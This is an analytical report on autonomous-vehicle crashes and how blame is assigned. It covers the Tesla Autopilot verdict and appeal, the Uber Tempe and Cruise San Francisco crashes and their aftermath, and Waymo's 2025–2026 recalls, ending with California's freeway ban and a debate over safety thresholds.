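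There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk, and McGee did not think Musk's claims had affected his decision to buy the car. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented its product. But McGee had probably watched online videos about the car, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel, and he said he had believed that Autopilot would stop for a parked car. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Bloom cited this belief as one reason McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible. She also let the plaintiffs argue that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly, partly because the risks might be hard to find in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

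Advertising can therefore affect blame in two ways. It can raise a driver's expectations, which makes the driver's mistake more understandable and the company's share of the blame larger. It can also change what jurors think of the company, whether or not the driver ever saw the advertising. Tesla objected to the second effect, arguing after the trial that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury, according to Electrek (2026). It is unclear from the verdict how much the statements mattered, because the same jurors also heard about the strikeouts and the silent alarms. It is also unclear how the case applies to robotaxi companies, since their passengers have no driving to neglect, but exaggerated promises could still turn jurors against them.

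### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla, which had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, appealed. Its supporters make their best case in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which business and insurance groups filed jointly in July. The plaintiffs had named three missing features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The groups argue that none of these was standard in 2019, that no car on sale then would have prevented the crash, and that Florida law judges a product by what was possible when the company made it. They add that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms, and perhaps collisions from behind. They warn that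 manufacturers will leave out safety features if adding one makes them liable for not adding more.

The point about false alarms is good. The argument is weaker on restricting Autopilot by location, because the car already limited its speed off highways, which suggests that it could tell what kind of road it was on. Tesla's better answer to that claim is that the restriction might not have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. A jury has to decide whether McGee would have been watching the road if he had been driving without Autopilot.

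The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

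## What followed the Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023

People in blame experiments read a settled description of a crash. After a real crash, the first account the public hears may be wrong, and investigators may need months to correct it. This happened after the two crashes that most damaged the reputation of driverless cars in the United States. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian, who survived. Neither company develops driverless cars today.

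### Tempe: the crash

At about 10 p.m., Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's modified Volvo approached at about 45 mph, the speed limit, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports, based on the software's logs, that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

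| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
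| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software detected an emergency. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, so they had programmed it to wait one second before braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second. After the wait, the car would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The operator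 turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's design switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The real system would probably have done worse, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was traveling slightly above the 43 mph limit for the system's pedestrian braking. But Uber and Volvo solved both compatibility problems after the crash, which suggests that Uber could have left the system on.

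The remaining safeguard was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads that night looking down toward where she had put her phone, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber had put two people in each test car until autumn 2017, when it cut the crew to one so that it could run more cars. It had video of its operators but rarely checked it, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the loss of attention that comes with supervising a machine that seldom fails.

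### Tempe: the first account and its correction

The next day, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said it would have been "difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode", whether a person or the software was driving. She told the San Francisco Chronicle that Herzberg had come "from the shadows right into the roadway" (Jenkins, 2018, *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault*). Moir relied on video from the car, in which Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Phoenix New Times noted that her department had barely begun its investigation.

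The camera had recorded much less than a person would have seen. Four days after the crash, police returned to the road at night with the same car and an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle to stand in for Herzberg. The officer at the wheel could see the stand-in from 637 feet away. The NTSB found that Vasquez had a clear line of sight for the whole 5.6 seconds, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

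In June, the police concluded that the crash had been "entirely avoidable", according to The Jakarta Post (2018). Hulu records showed that Vasquez's account had been streaming a talent show for about 42 minutes before the crash. Sperling (2018) reported in *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming 'The Voice' on Hulu* that cabin video showed her appearing to smirk or laugh while looking down. Her lawyers later said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone.

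The corrected account shifted the blame from Herzberg to Vasquez, with much less of it falling on Uber. Polk (2019), a prosecutor from another county who reviewed the case because the local office had worked with Uber, wrote that the video probably did not accurately show what happened, and found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes her lawyer's argument that, once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when".

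The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause but said that other factors contributed. These were Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, its failure to guard against their complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

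### Tempe: the end of Uber's program

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its testing there. The company quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. A year later it was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, Uber's revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

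Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020, almost three years after the crash. Aurora was a driverless-truck company co-founded by Chris Urmson, formerly of Google. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora and received a 26 percent stake. Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, reported that the unit was costing roughly $500 million a year and that investors had been urging Uber for months to rethink it. They listed the death among the unit's troubles, along with a damaging lawsuit from Waymo and the industry's discovery that the technology would take much longer than expected.

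### San Francisco: the crash

On October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in downtown San Francisco. Both set off when the light turned green. A woman then began crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. She passed in front of the robotaxi and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

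*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from reports Cruise commissioned from a law firm and an engineering consultancy.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is moving at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it has accelerated to about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
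| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, with her underneath |
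| 5.8 | The software detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi's software wrongly registered a side impact, and the car moved off again because it was programmed to pull over out of traffic after one. Remote staff connected within five seconds, when the car was already dragging the woman. Her legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout, but the software did not recognize them. The car stopped only because her body was interfering with the wheel, and otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

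Koopman criticizes five things the robotaxi did. It accelerated toward a pedestrian who was still in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down in that situation. The software also tracked the woman and the Nissan on colliding paths but did not treat this as a danger. The robotaxi braked too late, and would not have hit her if it had braked when she entered its lane. It then misjudged where it had hit her. Finally, it drove on without waiting for its remote staff, although it was supposed to presume that whatever it had hit might be a person.

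The late braking is the most debatable of these faults, because few human drivers could have reacted within half a second. It still matters, because the industry advertises fast reactions as an advantage of its cars. The decision to drive on is much harder to defend. Cruise's own consultants conceded that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and stopped to investigate.

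Cruise's errors resemble Uber's. In both cars, the software lost track of a pedestrian it had already detected, in Tempe because it changed its classification of her and in San Francisco after another car hit her. Uber had also suppressed braking to avoid the nuisance of false alarms, and Koopman suspects that Cruise made its cars pull over so quickly to avoid another nuisance, robotaxis blocking traffic, which had angered the public.

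### San Francisco: what Cruise told people

Early news reports blamed the robotaxi alone and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed otherwise. Its executives spent the night trying to correct the story, and one wrote to another, "We are under siege." Cruise (2024) published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's account of that effort, which draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former staff and contractors.

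At 12:16 a.m., Cruise's communications staff drafted a line for reporters: "The AV came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian." They did not yet know about the dragging. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer who had examined the car's data posted in an internal channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting that covered this. At 6:45 a.m., senior leaders discussed whether to correct the company's public statement and decided not to, partly because they thought editing it would damage their credibility.

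Cruise's staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" statement well into the afternoon, and outlets including CNBC and ABC News published versions of it. They also showed reporters a video that ended at about the moment the robotaxi hit the woman. The vice president of communications wrote that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". On October 5, a Forbes reporter asked whether the car had dragged her, and Cruise chose not to answer. The next day, Forbes published the claim that it had, attributing it to a local politician.

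Cruise's staff handled regulators differently, but with a similar result. They planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, let it "speak for itself", and answer any questions. Before meeting Cruise on October 3, NHTSA had asked by email what the car did after the impact and whether the software or remote staff could tell that someone was trapped underneath. Notes from Cruise's preparation show a company lawyer calling the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". At the meeting, nobody from Cruise mentioned the movement, and a poor internet connection kept interrupting the video.

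California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise showed it video of only part of the crash that day, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. A forensic review could not establish which video Cruise had played. The company's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and called the DMV's suspension of Cruise's permit a "self-inflicted wound". But the firm found that the evidence did not show anyone had meant to mislead regulators. Some of the evidence supports this, since Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours of the meeting and openly discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments that same day.

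The finding still deserves some caution because Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, were the firm's clients, and its lawyers did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor, noticed that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but left out General Motors' entirely. Even if the crash video had played perfectly, Cruise would not really have disclosed the most serious fact in it by relying on regulators to notice that fact themselves.

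### San Francisco: penalties and closure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 22 days after the crash. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and in November recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, ten other employees involved in briefing regulators left, and the company cut its workforce by 24 percent.

Cruise's three fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of its size. In January 2024, Cruise offered $75,000 to settle allegations that could have cost it $1.5 million, Fortune (2024) reported. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) settled for $112,500 in June. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September over the incomplete crash reports. In November, Cruise agreed with the Justice Department to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The admission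 is hard to reconcile with the law firm's milder conclusion, though companies sometimes make admissions to avoid a trial. The payment to the injured woman was far larger than the fines, at more than $8 million, according to a news report cited in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024).

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, 14 months after the crash. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

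### What did the damage?

In Uber's case, the death alone seems to have been enough for Arizona to suspend testing. The state did so eight days after the crash, even though the police chief had publicly said the crash was hard to avoid and investigators had not yet published anything about the software's errors. Uber's failures in disclosure did not play a large part either, since the police chief, not the company, had spoken too early.

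Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, which a human driver would not do. This probably mattered less to the public because the distracted operator was a more familiar explanation for the crash. That fits the experiments by Awad and Levine, in which people blamed the machine less when a human had also made a mistake.

The pedestrian in San Francisco survived, and Cruise could truthfully say that another driver had hit her first. Koopman argues that Cruise had to shut down its operations mainly because it failed to volunteer the bad news, more than because of the crash itself. The timing gives him some support, since Cruise kept its permits for three weeks after the crash and lost them soon after the DMV saw the full video.

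But the video also showed what the car had done. In its order, the DMV gave two kinds of reason, that the vehicles were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. If the DMV had learned on October 3 that a robotaxi had driven off with a woman underneath, it might well have suspended the fleet that day. Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, but the chief executive refused because he considered the crash an extremely rare event and thought the fleet's overall record was good. He was applying the safety argument that Cruise made in public to a specific hazard.

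Full disclosure would most likely have shortened Cruise's suspension. The company had to recall its cars in any case, but it could have returned to the road once it had changed the software. After the omissions came out, regulators also had to ask whether they could believe what Cruise said about the fix. Cruise had already lost much of its goodwill before October. In August, the CPUC approved the expansion that Cruise had promoted with its "Humans are terrible drivers" advertisement. A week later, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire truck and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

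Koopman thought people would find driving off with a trapped pedestrian the hardest behavior to forgive. Human drivers sometimes do worse. The Nissan's driver hit the same woman and fled, which drew little lasting attention. People know that some drivers flee, but they have no such familiar explanation for a car that hits someone, stops, and a twentieth of a second later pulls over as if after a minor bump.

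### Who absorbed the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person blamed for the failure of an automated system over which they had limited control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can protect the reputation of a technology, or of the company behind it, by taking the blame.

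Vasquez is an obvious candidate. Prosecutors charged only her, although other people had designed software that ignored jaywalkers, switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and removed the second operator. But the concept only partly fits her case, because she did have control. She could have braked, and the evidence suggests that she had time to stop the car. Her guilt does not remove Uber's responsibility, since the company relied on a person to watch attentively for hours and hardly checked whether she was doing it.

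Cruise had nobody in the car, so its executives emphasized the Nissan's driver. That driver deserved most of the blame for the first collision but none for the robotaxi moving again. A better example of a crumple zone may be the paralegal who drafted and filed the reports to NHTSA. The law firm said facts were missing from the reports because the paralegal had little oversight. But Koopman points out that internal messages show the deputy general counsel and the communications director approving a draft that left out the dragging.

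Jack Stilgoe focuses more on what people learn from a crash than on who is to blame. In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* (2018), a study of a Tesla driver's death in 2016, he argues that engineers' software learns from the road faster than society learns how to govern it. By that standard, the response to the Uber crash in Tempe was uneven. Uber corrected nearly every technical fault that the NTSB identified, but Arizona had still not begun to review applications for testing when the NTSB issued its report 20 months after the crash. The NTSB criticized the state's inaction and asked NHTSA to require companies to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, before testing on public roads.

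### What ended the programs

Neither case shows that a crash will end a driverless program. Uber kept its unit for almost three years after Herzberg's death and sold it in a year when it was cutting costly projects to try to become profitable. General Motors gave commercial reasons for closing Cruise. Companies have an interest in citing finances rather than their own misconduct, but the sums involved make GM's explanation plausible. The two causes are also hard to separate, because a year off the road made Cruise more expensive to rebuild and Waymo expanded in the meantime.

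Some programs ended without any such crash. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint developer of self-driving technology, in October 2022, when Ford decided that profitable driverless cars were too far off. Uber's unit and Cruise might likewise have failed for lack of money and patience, even without their crashes.

Isolating the effect of disclosure would require a case in which a robotaxi injured someone just as badly, in a way just as hard to excuse, and the company told regulators and reporters everything the same day. The United States has no clear example so far.

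## Repeated failures and a good average: Waymo in 2025 and 2026

On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways. The cars had kept driving into lanes that road crews had closed, even after the company changed its software to prevent it. These incidents had injured nobody, and Waymo was reporting 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. But that comparison excludes freeway miles, and no crash rate would have shown that the cars were repeating the same error after the software change.

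### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began taking passengers onto California freeways in November 2025. The first known problem occurred in the Phoenix area on April 11, 2026, when one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone. Five more cars did the same on April 19. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee then restricted freeway driving until the company improved how its cars responded to closures, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*.

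On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. "The Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge," a passenger recalled (The Washington Times, 2026). The committee met the next day, and Waymo paused freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami.

In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. Because it owns all its cars, a recall is mainly a legal notice and a software update. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that a car might enter a construction zone at speed because the software failed to recognize the zone or was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Waymo began updating the software on June 16 and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

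On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police drive ahead of traffic to slow it down. The Waymo moved briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it. The video spread widely, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo later listed eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, presumably including the three on Route 101, and three more on November 9.

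The DMV issued its order two days later. It called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Rides on city streets could continue. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways. The DMV gave no timeline.

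When the order became public on November 17, Waymo announced that it had also stopped freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. It said that the Route 101 incident had involved no collisions or injuries, and described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". On November 19 it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, over closed freeway lanes. Rivers reported that by the end of the month Waymo had no permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways.

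"Isolated" is a poor description of 24 incursions, seven of which happened on one day and five on another. By the method that Kalra and Paddock applied to deaths, the absence of injuries in all 24 shows with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of an injury is below about 12 percent per incursion. The last 11 happened within 40 days, a pace of about 100 a year. If one in 100 injured somebody, there would be about one injury a year, or five if the fleet grew fivefold and the problem remained.

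### School buses

The school-bus failures began earlier. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reported that the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents. In one of them, the district wrote, the car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, "while the student was still in the road".

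Waymo had assured the district in a November 5 letter that it had updated the software. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer, who found it alarming that five of the violations came after that letter. Some of the five may have happened before the final update reached every car on November 17. The district asked Waymo to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times. In an email sent on NHTSA's behalf, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to.

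In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would sometimes move off again too soon. Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) also mentions features designed to keep its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles. This suggests that those features may have contributed to the defect.

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, described the recall as "recognizing when our behavior should be better". Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that he also repeated the company's claim of twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school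 buses. To check that, an outsider would need to know how many stopped buses the cars and the human drivers had each encountered and how many they had illegally passed.

Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, the second of which involved a bus on a special-needs route. On November 6, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal check on whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the reported incidents had happened after November 17, 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

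That finding shows that the update did not solve the problem, but the rate of incidents per encounter may still have fallen. Although the total rose, the period after the update is about a year long, compared with a few months of incidents before it, and the fleet grew in the meantime.

### Floods, hand signals and emergency scenes

In April 2026 a flood in San Antonio swept away a Waymo robotaxi. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. As an interim remedy, it updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on where the cars could go.

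The second recall of November 2026 concerned police and other emergency workers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

| Recall filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
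|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off before a school bus had turned off its lights | Software update, complete on November 17, 2025; NHTSA is checking whether it worked |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flooded lanes but did not stop | Weather limits and new maps by April 20; no permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Software update from June 16 |
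| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | No freeway driving; no permanent remedy by November 30 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for hand signals | Software update, complete on November 6 |

In three of the five recalls, the car had detected the hazard and kept driving. The error was in deciding when it was safe to continue, which better sensors would not fix. Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* finds the same tendency to keep moving after collisions. One Waymo hit a metal barrier while turning and, like the Cruise car in San Francisco, tried to pull over, pushing the barrier along until it had scraped five parked vehicles. Companies have a reason to keep their cars moving, since a stopped robotaxi blocks traffic.

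Blocked traffic is also the main complaint of emergency services. Yoshida and Koopman describe police having to move stuck robotaxis at emergency scenes, and cars stranded across a city during a blackout because there were too few remote staff to help them. Reliable counts are scarce, since NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes but not cases where a robotaxi blocks a fire engine without crashing. California responded in April 2026 with rules that let emergency officials electronically order a company to clear its fleet from an area, or keep it away, within two minutes. A company whose cars don't comply may face limits on its permit or lose it, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

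### Risk hot spots and risk transfer

Koopman calls a pattern like this a risk hot spot, meaning incidents that share an identifiable feature, such as a broken traffic rule, a design flaw, a dangerous setting like a school zone, or a type of victim.

Koopman uses a thought experiment to explain why a good average cannot excuse a concentrated risk. In it, every car in the United States becomes autonomous tomorrow, and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a marked school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He guesses that news of the dead children would drown out news of the 30,000 lives saved, and thinks this would be reasonable. Human drivers kill about 7,500 pedestrians of all ages a year, so children would be in far more danger than they are now.

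Someone who accepts all of this could still prefer the new world, because 30,000 fewer people die in it. But a company that knew its cars ran red lights in school zones could correct that and keep the other benefits, so nobody would have to choose between the two worlds. Because the deaths in a hot spot share a cause that somebody can remove, leaving it in place is hard to excuse.

Risk transfer is a related problem, in which average safety improves while one group faces more danger. Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple the number of pedestrian deaths. Total deaths would fall 44 percent, from about 40,000 to about 22,600. People in cars would get all the benefit, while pedestrians who could not afford a robotaxi would face a much higher risk.

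Waymo's record contains hot spots but little sign of risk transfer. Its cars injure far fewer pedestrians and cyclists than its benchmark predicts. Evidence is lacking for smaller groups, such as road workers and schoolchildren. The closed-lane incidents exposed workers to a risk that the injury figures do not measure. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a Waymo that struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Together with the school-bus incidents, this crash is a good reason to publish separate figures for children, though one crash does not establish a pattern.

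### Several thresholds or one number

Koopman would replace the single comparison with a set of conditions and require a fleet to meet all of them. He gives eight examples. The last column below is a judgment based on the public evidence about Waymo.

| Condition | What it requires | Waymo at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | No more harm than comparable human driving | Met for injuries, unsettled for deaths |
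| Defensive driving | Avoids crashes as well as a competent commercial driver | No public comparison |
| No risk transfer | No substantial rise in risk for an identifiable group | Good for pedestrians and cyclists; unknown for road workers |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall | Met on closed lanes only by staying off freeways |
| Road rules | Breaks them only when a reasonable driver would | Doubtful because of school buses |
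| Non-negligence | Nothing that could cost a human driver their license | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Industry standards | Follows safety and security standards | Outsiders cannot fully check |
| Transport system | Does not raise total harm, for instance by adding traffic or weakening public transit | Unknown; nearly half its California miles carry no passenger |

The economist Herbert Simon called this way of deciding "satisficing". A decision-maker sets an acceptable level for each measure and takes an option that reaches them all, instead of looking for the best possible value of one measure. Suppose a company has two versions of its software. One cuts injury crashes by 82 percent but passes one stopped school bus in 500, while the other cuts them by 80 percent and passes one in 100,000. If the company considered only injury crashes, it would release the first. If it required at least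 a 50 percent cut in injury crashes and at most one bus passed in 10,000, it would have to release the second.

Optimizers could reply that they would include school buses in the number, with a suitable weight. Koopman objects that any weighting lets a company make up for a failure in one area with success in another. He asks, for example, whether preventing one passenger's death would entitle a car to ignore some red lights.

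One drawback of Koopman's conditions is that they rule out a fleet that prevents hundreds of injuries but narrowly misses one threshold, and nobody speaks for the people that fleet would have saved. The condition about the transport system is the hardest to defend as a strict threshold. A reader of his essay pointed out that robotaxis may let people take new trips, and that the value of those trips matters too. The reader added that society could cut deaths by enforcing a 40 mph limit on interstate highways, but should not accept that trade.

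### The case against the restrictions

Waymo's supporters can argue that a freeway ban makes some people less safe, because passengers who cannot take a robotaxi on the freeway will either take a longer trip through city streets, where crashes are more frequent per mile, or travel with a human driver. On the streets researchers have studied, Waymo's software is much less likely than a human driver to be in an injury crash. Kalra and Groves use a model of early deployment to make the same point about delay in general.

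They can also object that human drivers pass stopped school buses, drive into floodwater and enter closed lanes too, without anyone keeping count. Waymo covers as many miles in a year as about 15,000 average American drivers. If 15,000 people had together entered closed lanes 11 times in 40 days, it would not have been national news, and no state would have barred them all from its freeways. They can add that any large set of incidents will contain some clusters, so a company could never satisfy critics who required it to have none.

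The strongest part of the defense is that a software fix made after one car's mistake can reach every car in the fleet, whereas when a person drives into a construction zone, at most one driver learns from it. Bauranov, who wants stricter regulation, agrees that such fixes spread far faster than repairs to aircraft. On this view, an error that injures nobody is a lesson learned with little harm, and each recall is evidence that the system is working.

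### Where each side is right

The critics are right that a fix has to work as well as reach every car. Waymo's cars entered construction zones 13 times in the 38 days to May 18, before the software update, and 11 times in the 40 days to November 9, after it. The rate may have fallen, since the fleet was about 16 percent larger by then, but Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for the two periods. Even so, the same kind of incident kept happening. Because the cars share software, an error can spread across the fleet just as a fix can, and several cars can enter the same kind of closure on one day. This weakens the comparison with 15,000 separate drivers, whose mistakes are mostly independent.

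The defenders are right that raw counts are a poor guide without mileage or encounters, and that human drivers would look bad if cameras recorded them all the time. But they are wrong to treat concern about patterns as a demand for perfection. Koopman's conditions require performance comparable to that of competent people, and he says that once a fleet meets them there is no reason to hold it back for further improvement. Reimer sets a higher standard, telling Sataua that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

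Bauranov proposes a standard of "zero repeats," modeled on aviation, instead of zero crashes. After ice disabled the speed sensors of an Air France jet in 2009 and the crew lost control of it, regulators required stall training for airline pilots around the world, and other manufacturers tested their own sensors. An NHTSA recall applies only to the company that filed it. Bauranov wants NHTSA to be able to order every AV company to test for a failure that one of them has had.

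Whether a failure counts as a repeat depends on how it is defined. Waymo's engineers may see the closures of May and November as separate problems with different causes, while a road worker sees a car driving through the cones both times. Bauranov would define the failure by what the vehicle does, without specifying how the company must write its software. This definition supports the worker's view and is more useful to a regulator, who cannot inspect every line of code.

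The defense is weakest on freeways because Waymo's 82 percent figure does not cover them. Nobody outside the company can say whether its freeway driving prevented more harm than it risked. Waymo would help its case more by publishing its freeway miles and crashes than by repeating the average.

### What the order rested on

The DMV cited a pattern and a risk of severe harm as its reasons, and the order is consistent with both. The cars had entered construction zones on May 18, and did so again after "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to a DMV spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Workers on foot in those zones had no protection from a car moving at freeway speed. The agency limited the order to freeways and did not restrict the city service, which suggests that it was judging one hazard rather than the company's safety in general.

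Publicity is harder to rule out as a reason for the order. The spokesman said the traffic-break incident had contributed to it, and the video of that incident went viral. But the DMV's formal finding concerned construction zones, and three more cars had entered closed lanes two days before the order. The video may have added pressure to act quickly. Even without it, the agency would have had strong grounds to act, because the remedy Waymo offered in June had already failed.

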